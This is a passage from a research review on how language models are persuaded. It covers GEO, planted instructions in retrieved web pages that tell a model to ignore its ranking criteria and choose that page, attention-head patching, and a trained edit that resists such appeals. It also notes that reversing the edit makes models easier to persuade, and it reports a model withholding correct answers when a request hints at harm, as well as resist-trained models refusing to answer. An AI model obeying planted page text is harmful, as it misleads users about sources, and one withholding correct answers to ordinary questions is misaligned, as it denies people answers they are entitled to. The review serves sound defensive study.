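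CORE's advantage did not extend to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly rather than through a web search and usually ranked CORE's page last. CORE's result with ChatGPT is partly due to tuning, because ChatGPT's rankings guided the final revisions of the text. The products were also equivalent, so the models had little besides the wording to distinguish them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that rewriting would make the models rank a worse product higher.

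It is harder to say how common GEO is. According to Mint's *How businesses are manipulating ChatGPT results*, a growing number of small and midsize firms pay for favourable mentions by chatbots. Chatbots sent people to websites more than 230 million times in September 2025, three times as often as a year earlier. This traffic gives firms a reason to use GEO but doesn't measure how many do. Virji (2026) writes in *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* that hidden instructions already influence which vendors AI assistants recommend.

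BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* describes how a BBC reporter used just a blog post to get chatbots to call him the champion hot-dog eater among journalists. BGR notes that chatbots are easiest to mislead on subjects with little other coverage online. A model that repeats the only claim it finds may still be weighing evidence, but it should make clear how weak that evidence is.

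### Four pages and a planted instruction

Sun and colleagues took 998 queries, each with four retrieved pages, from the dataset that Aggarwal and colleagues released. The model acts as the part of a search engine that selects sources. It reads the query and the pages, then a list of options containing only the pages' labels, and replies with the letter of the best one. The system message describes the pages as untrusted and instructs the model to judge them by qualities such as relevance, accuracy and completeness, and never to follow requests inside them about ranking or selection.

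In the manipulated version, the researchers added a short passage to the end of one page. The passage tells the AI assistant to ignore the criteria and the competing pages, claims that this page is the best and most authoritative, and asks the assistant to answer with that page's letter. The rest of the prompt stays the same.

The task has no official right answer, so the researchers compared each choice with the one the same model made without the planted passage.

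| Model | Choice changed (all queries) | Planted page chosen (held-out queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 58.8% | 83.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30.9% | 51.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 43.3% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 31.2% | 51.6% |

The first column counts every change, including changes to a page with no planted passage. The second covers only about 150 queries, which the researchers set aside to test an edit that makes the model choose planted pages less often. The second column includes cases in which the model would have chosen the planted page anyway.

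If that would have happened about a quarter of the time, Llama's two figures fit together well, since 25% plus 59% is 84%. OLMo's don't, because a rise from 25% to 47% would account for only about half of its changed choices. Many of the others probably went to pages without the instruction. OLMo's choices were also often close. When the researchers again required the chosen letter to lead by at least 10 percentage points in both runs, 231 of OLMo's 432 changed choices remained, compared with 528 of 587 for Llama. The added passage may have disrupted OLMo's choices as much as it steered them toward the page with the instruction. A control with neutral text of the same length would show how often any addition changes the choice.

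### The heads behind the choice

The researchers again patched every head at the last token, this time from the run without the planted passage into the run with it. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the probability of the original choice.

| Model | Decision head from the factual questions | Rank | Points restored | Best other head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | L17H24 | 1 | 32.2 | 12.2 (L15H8) |
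| Gemma 3 12B | L29H11 | 2 | 27.6 | 32.6 (L28H6) |
| OLMo 2 7B | L18H19 | 1 | 21.2 | 7.7 (L16H1) |

Gemma's top head here, L28H6, ranked second on the factual questions. The two heads' confidence intervals overlap, so the change in order may mean little.

In Qwen, no single head stands out. The ten highest-scoring heads restored between 7.7 and 14.4 points each. In a separate run, Qwen's two decision heads restored 13.9 and 10.3 points when patched alone but 47.6 when patched together, about twice the sum. The reason is probably the same as with the factual appeals.

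In Llama, OLMo and Qwen, restoring only these heads' attention patterns, over both the pages and the list of options, had nearly the same effect as restoring their whole output. In Gemma, it had 83% of the effect. A planted instruction therefore acts on the decision heads mainly by redirecting their attention, as an appeal does.

In Llama, earlier heads are more prominent here than on the factual questions. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads are in layers 13 to 16, before the decision head, compared with three for appeals. The opinion heads are in similar layers, so the model may process planted orders partly the same way as a user's stated opinion. Patching the same heads on both tasks would test this.

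Sun and colleagues claim that GEO succeeds by amplifying the same pathway as persuasion. Their evidence supports this for the last stage of the pathway. They used only the factual questions when they patched earlier heads to trace information from the appeal to the option lines. They also fitted the option-routing feature separately for each task. Pushing the web-page version by eight standard deviations switched the models to a target page in 48% to 62% of the cases where they had preferred another. This confirms that one direction can control the choice of page, but a different direction may control the choice between Jonah and Noah. Steering the choice of page with the direction fitted to appeals would test whether the two tasks share a feature as well as a head.

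### An order instead of a reason

A false appeal, such as the one about whales, offers a reason that would count if it were true. By contrast, the planted passage's order to choose the page is no evidence that the page is good, and its claim of authority is weak evidence because the owner of any page could add the same words.

Bayes' rule shows how much the passage should matter:

$$\frac{P(\text{best} \mid \text{passage})}{P(\text{not best} \mid \text{passage})} = \frac{P(\text{best})}{P(\text{not best})} \times \frac{P(\text{passage} \mid \text{best})}{P(\text{passage} \mid \text{not best})}$$

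If good and bad pages were equally likely to contain such a passage, the last ratio would be 1 and the model should ignore the passage. Owners of worse pages probably have more reason to plant one, which would make the ratio less than 1. With a ratio of 0.5, a page's chance of being the best would drop from 40% to 25%, so a model that switches to the page because of the passage has moved in the wrong direction.

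But the model may have judged the pages correctly and then obeyed the order, rather than weighing the passage as evidence and getting it wrong. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, and a model can treat a command in text it is only supposed to assess as if it came from its user or operator. Attacks that exploit this failure are usually called indirect prompt injection, which Sun and colleagues say their set-up simulates. Persuasion changes the model's assessment of the options, whereas an order can change its choice without changing that assessment. Because the model answers with a single letter, we can't tell from the answer which of these happened.

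The planted passage combines an order with a claim of authority, and the researchers tested only one wording, so the results can't show which part influenced the model's choice. Testing the order and the claim separately would help. Another useful test would put a passage in page B that orders the model to choose page C. A model that obeys the order would choose C, while one that favors whichever page contains the unusual text would choose B.

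The distinction also matters for judging GEO. Martinez notes that helpful rewrites, adversarial text and planted instructions all reach the model through a page's text. He proposes accepting edits that are truthful, preserve the page's meaning, are open about what they do and contain no hidden instructions. Edits that look like evidence can fail this standard. Kong and colleagues ran an automated check for figures that a product's specifications didn't support, and it flagged all 80 descriptions produced by a method that adds statistics.

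### What this means for search assistants

If arguments and orders redirect the same heads, removing commands from web pages would block only one way of influencing them, because a page's owner could still rely on favourable wording. The site that Kong and colleagues built screens submissions for malicious content aimed at AI systems, yet CORE's pages still came first most of the time on three commercial search tools. Those tools may not have decision heads like those in the small open models, but the result shows that a page can gain an advantage without an obvious attack.

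A monitor that watched only the decision heads could detect that their attention had shifted to another page, but not whether the page's evidence justified the shift. These heads also help models change their answers when a text supplies good evidence, so a shift towards a planted page could look much like a shift towards a better one. To tell the two apart, the monitor would have to examine earlier activity for signs that the model was processing a command.

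A head that carries the selected option to the last token is likely to matter whatever led the model to select that option. The shared heads therefore don't imply that the model treats an instruction to choose an option as a reason to choose it.

Sun and colleagues gave the model four fixed pages, so the planted page never had to compete for retrieval, as it would in a real search. The rates of 31% to 59% therefore don't estimate how often an attack would succeed on a real search assistant. OpenAI and Google told the journalist whose column Mint republished that they take measures against low-credibility sources and attempts to game their systems. Chen (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, found that AI search tools favour third-party sources over companies' own pages much more strongly than Google does, which would put many self-promoting pages at a disadvantage.

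Search assistants also write answers that may draw on several pages. A planted instruction might affect one sentence and leave the rest accurate, or make the assistant cite a page without adopting its claims. The experiment doesn't measure either effect, because the model only returns the letter of the page it chooses and doesn't write an answer from that page.

The experiment also did not include the edits that GEO usually involves, such as added quotations, statistics or more fluent wording. Kong and colleagues' product pages would suit a study of these edits because the underlying products are equivalent. Researchers could patch the decision heads between runs with the original and the rewritten text. They would first need an open model that responds to the rewriting. The one small open model in Kong and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5 3B, put CORE's page first for only 24% of the brands, not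 far above chance.

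## Editing the heads to resist persuasion

An appeal shifts a decision head's attention from the right option to the persuasion target, so a change to the head's keys might prevent the switch. In the first version of their paper, Sun and colleagues suggested that their findings could lead to defences but did not test any. For the revised version, they trained a very small edit to the decision heads' keys and measured how often the models still switched to the target.

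### Two directions per head

A head computes the key at each position by multiplying the vector there by a fixed matrix. The edit adds a correction to that key:

$$\Delta k_j = B A^\top x_j$$

Here *x_j* is the vector from which the head computes its key at position *j*. The matrix *A* has two columns, each a direction in that vector's space, and reduces the vector to two numbers. The matrix *B* turns those numbers into a change in the key. This is called a rank-2 update because the change depends on *x_j* only through those two numbers. For Llama's decision head, *A* and *B* together contain 8,448 numbers, about one for every million weights in the model.

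In Llama, if we leave out the rotation for token position, the edit changes an option's attention logit in proportion to

$$\Delta z_j \propto (b_1^\top q)(a_1^\top x_j) + (b_2^\top q)(a_2^\top x_j)$$

where *q* is the query at the last token, and *a* and *b* are the columns of the two matrices. As in the rank-one approximation, only one factor in each product differs between options, so the edit can favour Canberra over Sydney only if their vectors already differ along *a*₁ or *a*₂.

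The rest of the model stays fixed, including the query, the content that the head copies and the other heads in the same layer. The edit acts only when a decision head computes where the last token should attend. Later layers process the head's new output as usual. Qwen's two decision heads each have their own pair of matrices, and the researchers trained both pairs together.

### What the training rewards

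For each model, Sun and colleagues used questions that it answered correctly on the clean prompt with a lead of at least 10 percentage points. They included all nine appeals for each question, even those the model already resisted, and used different questions for validation and testing.

The training loss for a prompt with an appeal has three main parts. The first falls as the right letter becomes more likely. The second falls as the edited model's probabilities for A to D get closer to those the original model gave without the appeal. The third acts on the decision head's attention:

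$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\phi(0.5 - \delta_c) + \phi(0.5 + \delta_t) + \phi(1 - \delta_c + \delta_t)\right], \qquad \phi(x) = \log(1 + e^x)$$

Here *δ_c* is the average change that the edit makes to the attention logits of the right option's tokens, and *δ_t* is the same for the persuasion target. If the edit changes nothing, this part of the loss is 1.09. If it raises the right option's average logit by 2 and lowers the target's by 2, the loss falls to 0.15.

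Every fourth training step also penalises changes to the model's answers on clean prompts. The researchers ran the training three times per model. From the versions that kept at least 90% accuracy on the validation questions without appeals, they chose the one with the highest accuracy under appeals.

### Results on factual questions

The table gives accuracy on the test questions after an appeal. Sun and colleagues made the reversed edit by flipping the sign of the learned correction. The last column shows how often the edited model gave the same answer as the original model on clean prompts.

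| Model | No edit | Edit | Reversed edit | Clean answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.7% | 75.1% | 22.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 67.6% | 79.9% | 36.6% | 95.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 48.8% | 90.1% | 7.1% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.4% | 75.1% | 14.8% | 95.2% |

The edit cut the number of wrong answers by 81% in OLMo, by a little under half in Llama and Qwen, and by 38% in Gemma. The prompts already included an instruction not to let the user's arguments decide the answer, so these reductions are in addition to any that instruction produced.

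The same training applied to randomly chosen heads changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. So did random directions of matching size in the decision heads. The gains therefore depend on both the choice of head and the learned directions.

The reversed edit made every model much easier to persuade, and three of the four then scored below the 25% they would get by guessing. Anyone with access to an open model's weights could edit it in the same way.

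The test sets are small. The percentages imply 42 questions for Llama and Qwen, 47 for Gemma and 28 for OLMo, with nine appeals for each question. The edit changed only one or two clean answers per model, so the true rate of damage could be several times higher than measured or close to zero. The 95% confidence interval for Llama's accuracy with the edit is 65% to 85%.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the edit depends on the type of appeal. They trained new versions on two of the three types and tested each on the third. The table shows the gain in accuracy on the withheld type, in percentage points.

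| Model | Credibility withheld | Emotion withheld | Logic withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 24.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.2 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 34.5 | 44.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.4 | 23.0 | 19.8 |

All twelve confidence intervals lie above zero. Only Llama's gain on emotional appeals was clearly smaller, by 10.7 points, than its gain on the types it had trained on. These versions kept 89% to 98% of clean answers.

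The edit evidently doesn't rely on one style of argument. But for each question, all three types of argument support the same wrong option in the same format, so an edit that made the model resist whatever option this format supports would also pass the test.

### The cost on web pages

Sun and colleagues trained separate edits for the web-page task, which has no official right answer. The training lowers the model's preference for the page with the planted instruction relative to the other three pages, without favouring any of those three. As before, a periodic penalty discourages the edits from changing the model's choices among pages without planted text.

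| Model | Planted page chosen, no edit | Planted page chosen, edit | Ordinary choices kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 83.7% | 36.6% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51.6% | 22.9% | 82.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47.1% | 2.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 51.6% | 19.6% | 79.1% |

The edited models chose planted pages far less often, but they also changed between 18% and 32% of their choices when no page contained an instruction. The contrast with the factual questions is partly due to the design. The web-page test included every query, while the factual test left out questions on which the model's clean answer was nearly tied, which a slight push can reverse. The researchers also accepted versions that kept only 75% of ordinary choices on the validation queries. The changed choices aren't necessarily worse, and human ratings of the pages would show whether quality fell.

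OLMo's 2% is suspiciously low. If OLMo would have chosen the planted page about a quarter of the time without the passage, the edited model now rejects many pages that the original preferred on their merits. The training encourages this because it makes the planted page less likely to be chosen even when the original model chose it without the passage. This penalizes manipulation, but someone could also make the model reject a competitor's page by adding such a passage to it, for instance in a comment.

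Training random heads also lowered OLMo's rate, from 47.1% to 39.9%, so a small part of the effect may not depend on the decision head. In the other three models, training random heads changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

### Removing the feature or correcting it

In the abstract of the first version, Sun and colleagues claim that removing the option-routing feature "blocks persuasion". In that version's experiments, they strengthen or weaken the feature at a chosen option and record how often the model selects that option. They don't measure how many appeals fail after the feature is removed.

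The revised paper doesn't measure this either. It removes the feature only as a first step in steering. The successful defence is the trained edit, which changes the keys without deleting the feature. The edit's two directions can also differ from the option-routing feature.

Removal and correction should have different effects. The table shows the decision head's attention in the invented example about Australia's capital. Under the rank-one approximation, removing the feature sets every key term to zero and makes all four logits equal. The last column shows a correction that raises Canberra's logit by 2 and lowers Sydney's by 2.

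| Option | After the appeal | Feature removed | Keys corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Melbourne | 2% | 25% | 2% |
| B. Canberra | 11% | 25% | 85% |
| C. Perth | <1% | 25% | <1% |
| D. Sydney | 87% | 25% | 13% |

After removal, the head copies an equal mixture of the four option codes, which lies near the centre of the tetrahedron and favours no option. The appeal can no longer act through this head, but the head also stops supporting Canberra, even on a clean prompt, so the answer depends on the other heads. A real head would still favour some options over others, because the approximation leaves out part of what directs its attention.

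Removal might still reduce persuasion if the other heads push towards the right answer. Testing this would require measuring accuracy with the feature removed, both with and without appeals. Correction avoids the loss of function, but it has to use something in the option vectors to determine which option to raise.

### Whether an edited model accepts a true correction

Every appeal in the training set argues for a wrong answer to a question the model already gets right. A model that ignored all appeals and repeated its clean answer would therefore do almost perfectly, and the second part of the loss rewards this behavior. Sun and colleagues did not test whether an edited model that first answers wrongly accepts an appeal for the right answer. This gap is serious because the same heads help models change their answers on BBQ when the context justifies it.

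The edit works on new questions, so it must use some general difference between the right option and the target. It might make the model less likely to choose whichever option the appeal supports, or more likely to choose the option it would have chosen without the appeal. It might also respond to a sign that the appeal's claim is false. In the training data, all three rules lead to the same answers.

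The training's starting point slightly favours the second rule. Sun and colleagues initialised the first column of *A* with the average difference between the right option and the target on clean prompts, where no appeal supports either. But training could then change that direction, so the final edit may use something else.

The three rules would give different results when the user argues for the true answer. Suppose the model answers Canberra and the user gives a sound argument for Canberra. An edit that lowers the option the user supports could turn the model away from the right answer, while the other two rules would leave the answer alone. If the model instead answers Sydney and the user makes the same argument, an edit that protects the model's original choice would keep it wrong. Only an edit that responds to falsehood would let the model change to the right answer.

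The FARM questions could be used for this test, since each of the four models got at least a third of them wrong on the clean prompt. Someone would have to write appeals for the right answers in the same style as the existing ones. A quicker check would be to run the edited models on the BBQ pairs and count how often they still choose the right person when the context identifies that person.

Placing the appeals after the options would also help. An edit that lowers the supported option would then have no information about which one to lower, but an edit that protects the model's original choice could still work.

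### Training on both kinds of persuasion

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) showed in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* that rewarding only resistance can make a model very bad at accepting corrections. They trained models on conversations in which the other speaker is sometimes right. They used LoRA, which also adds small low-rank matrices to frozen weights, but they didn't confine it to a few heads chosen for their role in persuasion.

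To create the training data, two small models discussed trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies. When persuading, it argued by logic, emotion or credibility, as in FARM. When responding, it followed an instruction either to resist or to be open to persuasion. Each reply *y* received a score:

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in \text{replies to } y} s(y')$$

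The first term is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose one reply keeps to Canberra and leads to two more replies that also give Canberra, so it scores 3. Another reply to the same message switches to Sydney and leads to only one later reply with the right answer, so it scores 1. The training then teaches the model to prefer the higher-scoring reply. When the model started with the wrong answer, the preferred reply is often the one that accepts the other speaker's correction.

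Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compared training a model on equal numbers of examples of resisting and accepting persuasion with training it on only one kind. In half of the test conversations, the model had the right answer and the other speaker argued for a wrong one, and in the other half, the model had a wrong answer and the other speaker argued for the right one.

| Model | Training | Right answer kept | Right answer accepted |
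|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| | Resisting only | 64.7% | 22.4% |
| | Both | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% |
| | Resisting only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| | Both | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| | Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| | Both | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Resist-only training cut all three models' acceptance of right answers by about two thirds or more. Balanced training largely avoided this loss and, in both Llama models, also did better at keeping right answers. The resist-only results for the 70-billion-parameter model varied widely between runs, partly because some runs taught it to refuse to answer.

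The researchers also tested the 70-billion-parameter model on the part of FARM that Sun and colleagues later used, with logical appeals over several rounds. The model adopted the false claim in 57% of cases before training, 9% after resist-only training and 16% after balanced training. Resist-only training looks better on this test, but the test doesn't measure whether the model still accepts right answers, and after that training it accepted only 14% of them. The tests of the decision-head edit on appeals don't measure this either.

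Excessive resistance also causes problems when models work together. In discussions with an untrained 8-billion-parameter model, the resist-only 70-billion-parameter model kept disagreeing or refused to answer. This made it the less accurate of the two despite its size, and it also lowered the smaller model's accuracy. With balanced training, the pair averaged 74.2% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for two untrained models, and the result depended much less on which model went first.

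Balanced training may teach a model to compare answers without teaching it to judge arguments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict when the trained 8-billion-parameter model would switch to the other speaker's answer. The model's probabilities for the two answers predicted this with 95.9% accuracy, and adding four other features raised the accuracy only to 96.4%. How confident either speaker sounded made no significant difference.

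This kind of comparison is a form of weighing, and it works well on trivia, where the model usually rates the right answer as more plausible. It could fail when someone gives good evidence for a fact the model never learned, because the model might rate the right answer as improbable. The argument could still have some influence by raising that rating. But the training data included the same types of argument for right and wrong answers, so the type alone gave the model little basis for choosing between them.

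The decision-head edit could use the same balance. Researchers would add questions that the model gets wrong, pair them with appeals for the right answer, and drop the reward for repeating the clean answer on those prompts. If two directions per head were enough to resist false appeals and accept true ones, the option vectors would have to contain information that distinguishes them. If the edit failed, that information might be absent, or using it might require changing more of the model.

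### Whether the decision heads are the best place to edit

The successful edit alone doesn't show that persuasion is located in the decision heads. Nor does it show that an edit's effect grows with a head's measured importance, that the behaviour can change only there, or that no other place would work better. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) studied edits to facts stored in language models and found that the component causal methods identify as important for a fact need not be the best place to change it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines whether a successful edit is evidence of where a behaviour is located.

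The results from Sun and colleagues give no sign that a larger patching effect means a more effective edit. Patching OLMo's decision head restored 36 percentage points of probability, the least for any model's decision head or pair of heads, but editing it removed the largest share of wrong answers. In Gemma, patching restored 66 points and the edit removed the smallest share. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the patching used only successful appeals. A better test would be to edit several heads in one model, from the largest patching effect to the smallest.

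The comparison with random heads shows that editing the decision heads works better than editing arbitrary ones, but this is a weak test. A stronger test would be to compare them with the heads ranked just below them and with the earlier heads that carry information from the appeal to the option lines. Ablating opinion heads and Pandey's training of small matrices across the attention layers are among the interventions that have also reduced sycophantic agreement without targeting decision heads. Nobody has compared all of these on the same appeals.

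Editing a few heads can still have practical advantages. *Steering at the Source* identifies three attention heads that govern a model's persona and style. Steering the residual stream can also change the persona, but it often makes the text less coherent, which the study attributes to the many unrelated features the stream carries. Steering only the three heads controls the persona with less loss of coherence. Genadi and colleagues likewise had more success against reversals by steering attention heads than by steering the residual stream.

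Editing a decision head blocks appeals effectively, but it is a poor way to separate true appeals from false ones unless the option vectors already mark the difference. An earlier edit could act while the model still represents the source of a claim separately from the option it supports. Kumar and Chopra found separate directions for endorsements from users and from other sources, so researchers could try reducing the influence of one while leaving the other intact. They would then need to test this edit and the decision-head edit on the same mix of true and false appeals.

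## Larger models, longer answers and reasoning

Sun and colleagues found the decision heads in models with 4 to 12 billion parameters that answered with a single letter. Many assistants are larger and reason before writing out an answer. In related work, Chen and colleagues' opinion heads also act when a model writes its own answer to a trivia question, and Pandey's largest model has 72 billion parameters. For the heads that select an option, the closest evidence from a commercial model concerns harmful requests rather than persuasion.

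### A harmful topic instead of an appeal

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions that Goel and colleagues gave it. When they prefaced each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%.

Guessing between two options would score about 50%, and a model that always withheld the right answer would score close to zero. Either Haiku withheld the right answer on about half of the questions, or the statement left Haiku with little preference between the options.

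The researchers tested three explanations. The first was that the harmful context changes which option the model treats as correct. They used the features normally active at correct answers as a stand-in for this. These features weakened, but in about 93% of cases they were still more active at the right option than at the wrong one.

The heads themselves often attended to the wrong option. This rules out the second explanation, in which the heads still bring the right answer forward and only a later component reverses it.

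The evidence supports the third explanation, that refusal features interfere with attention. One feature stood out in the heads' queries. In ordinary text, it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Steering against this feature restored accuracy to 93%, and steering against it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked just as well.

In simplified form, the attention logit of option *j* is then the difference between two products:

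$$z_j \approx a\,c_j - b\,h_j$$

Here *c_j* is the strength of the correct-answer features at option *j*, and *h_j* is that of the features that detect harm. The query sets *a*, which grows with the need for a multiple-choice answer, and *b*, which grows with the strength of the refusal feature. Harm features that are equally strong at both options cancel out, so the refusal feature can favour the wrong option only if the harm features are stronger at the right one.

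Suppose the correct-answer term puts the right option ahead by 3 and the harm term pulls it back by 3.2. The right option then gets 45% of the attention split between the two options. Setting *b* to zero raises this to 95%.

The formula also predicts that making the wrong option look more harmful, or the right option less harmful, should help. When Goel and colleagues made the wrong option look more harmful, accuracy rose to 81%, but making the right option look less harmful did not consistently help. They suggest that the model may assess harm through several features and layers, so weakening one feature would not be enough.

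Sun and colleagues' approximation of one score per option would clearly leave out something important here, because the heads respond to both correctness and harm, and the query sets how much each counts. A copying head can therefore carry out a choice that depends on two separate assessments made elsewhere in the model. But nobody argued for the wrong option, so the experiment doesn't show how Haiku treats arguments.

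The base model still scored 100% with the harmful statements, so chat training must have created this mechanism or extended an existing one to these questions. Goel and colleagues describe all of this work as preliminary.

### An irrelevant number

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied the effect of mentioning an option without arguing for it, which the appeals can't isolate. They used anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it.

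The experiment used 100 questions with numerical answers, each with nine options. For one question, the right answer is 27 days. The prompt begins with an unrelated sentence about a slot machine. That sentence contains either 15 or 49, and both numbers are also among the options. In the control prompt, a string of X's replaces the number.

The researchers measured how far the slot machine's number lowered the right option's logit relative to the option that matched the number. For high numbers, the average drop was 7.1 in the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B and 2.3 in its base version. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 1.4 in the chat version and 0.3 in the base version. A slot machine's number is no evidence about a length of time, so any shift towards it is an error. Merely mentioning an option can evidently make it more competitive, though the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

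The effect also depends on how many options the question offers. The chat version of Qwen shifted in the expected direction for both the low and the high number on 66% of questions with nine options, 24% with four and only 2% with two. Results from four-option questions may therefore not hold even for other multiple-choice formats.

To find how the number reaches the answer, Owusu and colleagues ranked the connections between components as well as the components themselves. They estimated each connection's importance from gradients, because patching all of them one by one would take too long. Then they kept the highest-ranked connections, a circuit *C*, at their values from the control prompt and gave everything else its values from the prompt with the number. The score is

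$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is the right option's logit minus that of the option matching the number, *N* is the whole network and ∅ is an empty circuit. If *m* is 4 in the control run and 1 with nothing kept, a circuit that brings it to 3.4 scores 0.8.

Circuits made of connections recovered the control behaviour at smaller sizes than circuits made of whole components, partly because connections are a finer unit. The difference is still a reason to treat a list of important heads as incomplete, since one head may send its output to some components that matter and many that don't.

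Of the top 5% of connections, about two thirds were the same for low and high numbers, and almost as many (64% to 66%) were the same in the base and chat versions of a model. Despite this similar overlap, circuits transferred more reliably between low and high numbers in the same model than between versions. Transfer between versions was often good for high numbers but poor for low ones. For example, when tested on low numbers in the base Qwen model, the model's own circuit scored 0.92 and the chat version's circuit scored only 0.29.

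The strongest early heads that Chen and colleagues found were also mostly the same in a base and a chat model. The anchoring results suggest that the list of strongest heads can stay much the same while the connections that matter change. A developer who edited the decision heads would therefore need to retest the edit after any further training.

### Copying from the model's own reasoning

A model that reasons before answering writes many tokens after the question. The last token before the answer can then attend to this reasoning as well as to the options.

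Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a much larger model. They found that the heads that attend most from the final answer to the reasoning are mostly in the middle layers. As the model writes its answer, the attention of these heads tends to move through the reasoning in step with it. It often stops near words such as "wait", where the model starts checking its work or trying another approach.

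The researchers selected these heads by attention weight and did not patch them. Their causal test used pairs of similar questions with different answers, such as how many sides a pentagon has and how many a hexagon has. They swapped the whole residual-stream vector at the token near the end of the reasoning where the model states its answer. In one example, this closed up to about half of the logit gap between the two runs. The effect passed from the reasoning to the final answer in the middle layers, roughly where the heads are.

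This shows that the final answer depends on the conclusion the model has just written, but not that it depends on the earlier reasoning steps. In the last stage, the model may again be copying, this time from its own conclusion instead of an option line. If so, an appeal would mainly act while the model writes its reasoning, and restoring a decision head's attention at the last token could be too late to help.

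### Whether the choice comes first

The reasoning might also justify a choice the model has already made. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four tasks that each had two possible answers, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

Probes trained to predict the final answer from the last token before the reasoning began had an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of 20 combinations of model and task. The exceptions were all five models on logical deduction, where it was between 0.69 and 0.88, and one model on sport. Reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%. Models seem to settle on answers to easy questions before they start reasoning, and to work out at least part of the answer to harder ones as they write.

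Cox and colleagues found that steering along a probe's direction changed answers more often than steering in random directions. The reasoning sometimes changed to fit the new answer, as when a model invented the claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball. But they steered at every token the model wrote, including the answer, so the steering may have changed the final letter directly rather than a choice made before the reasoning. Steering had little effect on the one model they tested that had been trained specifically to reason.

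Choosing an answer early doesn't make a model stick to it. In one task, spotting anachronisms, all five models gave up more than half of the tested correct answers when the researchers replaced their reasoning with a version containing a mistake. Reasoning contributed least to accuracy on that task. The false reasoning works much like an appeal, except that it appears in the model's own reply.

### Whether reasoning protects against persuasion

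In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in six models. On about 3,000 questions with a right answer, the prompt suggested a wrong one as the view of either the user or a Stanford professor. The table shows how often a model that had been right without the suggestion switched to the suggested answer.

| Model | User, direct | User, reasoning | Professor, direct | Professor, reasoning |
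|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |

Reasoning made five of the models harder to mislead, some of them much harder, but it made Claude 3.5 Sonnet easier to mislead. The comparison with direct answers is less informative for o3-mini, which does hidden reasoning even when the prompt asks for a direct answer.

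Feng and colleagues also tracked how far the three smaller open models leaned towards the suggested answer at intervals through the reasoning. They used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. When reasoning kept a model from giving in, the model leaned towards the suggestion at first and then moved away from it, whereas when reasoning led it to give in, it moved towards the suggestion. They conclude that the model's choice develops as it reasons.

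Some of this pattern follows from how the cases were sorted. In a "rescued" case, the model gave in when it answered directly but not when it reasoned, so a change in its leaning is not surprising. Averaging many cases could also make sudden switches at different points look like gradual change. The results are still evidence against the idea that the choice is always fixed before the reasoning starts, and they are compatible with those of Cox and colleagues if the timing of the choice depends on the question.

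The written reasoning was a poor guide to what had changed. In rescued cases, it usually didn't mention the suggestion. When a model gave in on a question with a right answer, its reasoning most often supported another answer, or none, before the model abruptly switched to the suggested one. Heads that select an option could cause that switch, and patching them at the final letter in these cases would test this.

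*Reasoning or Rambling?* also found that switching on a model's reasoning mode lowered the rate at which another model talked it out of a correct answer. The average drop was 3.4 percentage points when the persuading model sent only its argument and 10.4 when it also sent its own reasoning.

The study then varied what the persuading model sent. Persuasion succeeded in 46.3% of cases with the argument alone and in 65.8% when the persuader's reasoning was added. Replacing that reasoning with padding of the same length gave 62.3%, with random tokens 61.6%, and with repetitions of the conclusion 70.9%. Most of the gain from adding the reasoning therefore didn't depend on its content. Repetition could work by mentioning the target more often, but random tokens neither name the target nor support it, so length must matter in some other way.

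The content of the reasoning still had an effect. When *Reasoning or Rambling?* substituted another model's reasoning about the same question, the persuasion success rate fell to 32.4%, below the rate for the argument alone. The persuaded models evidently responded to something in the substituted text, perhaps a conflict between its conclusion and the argument's.

### Newer models under pressure

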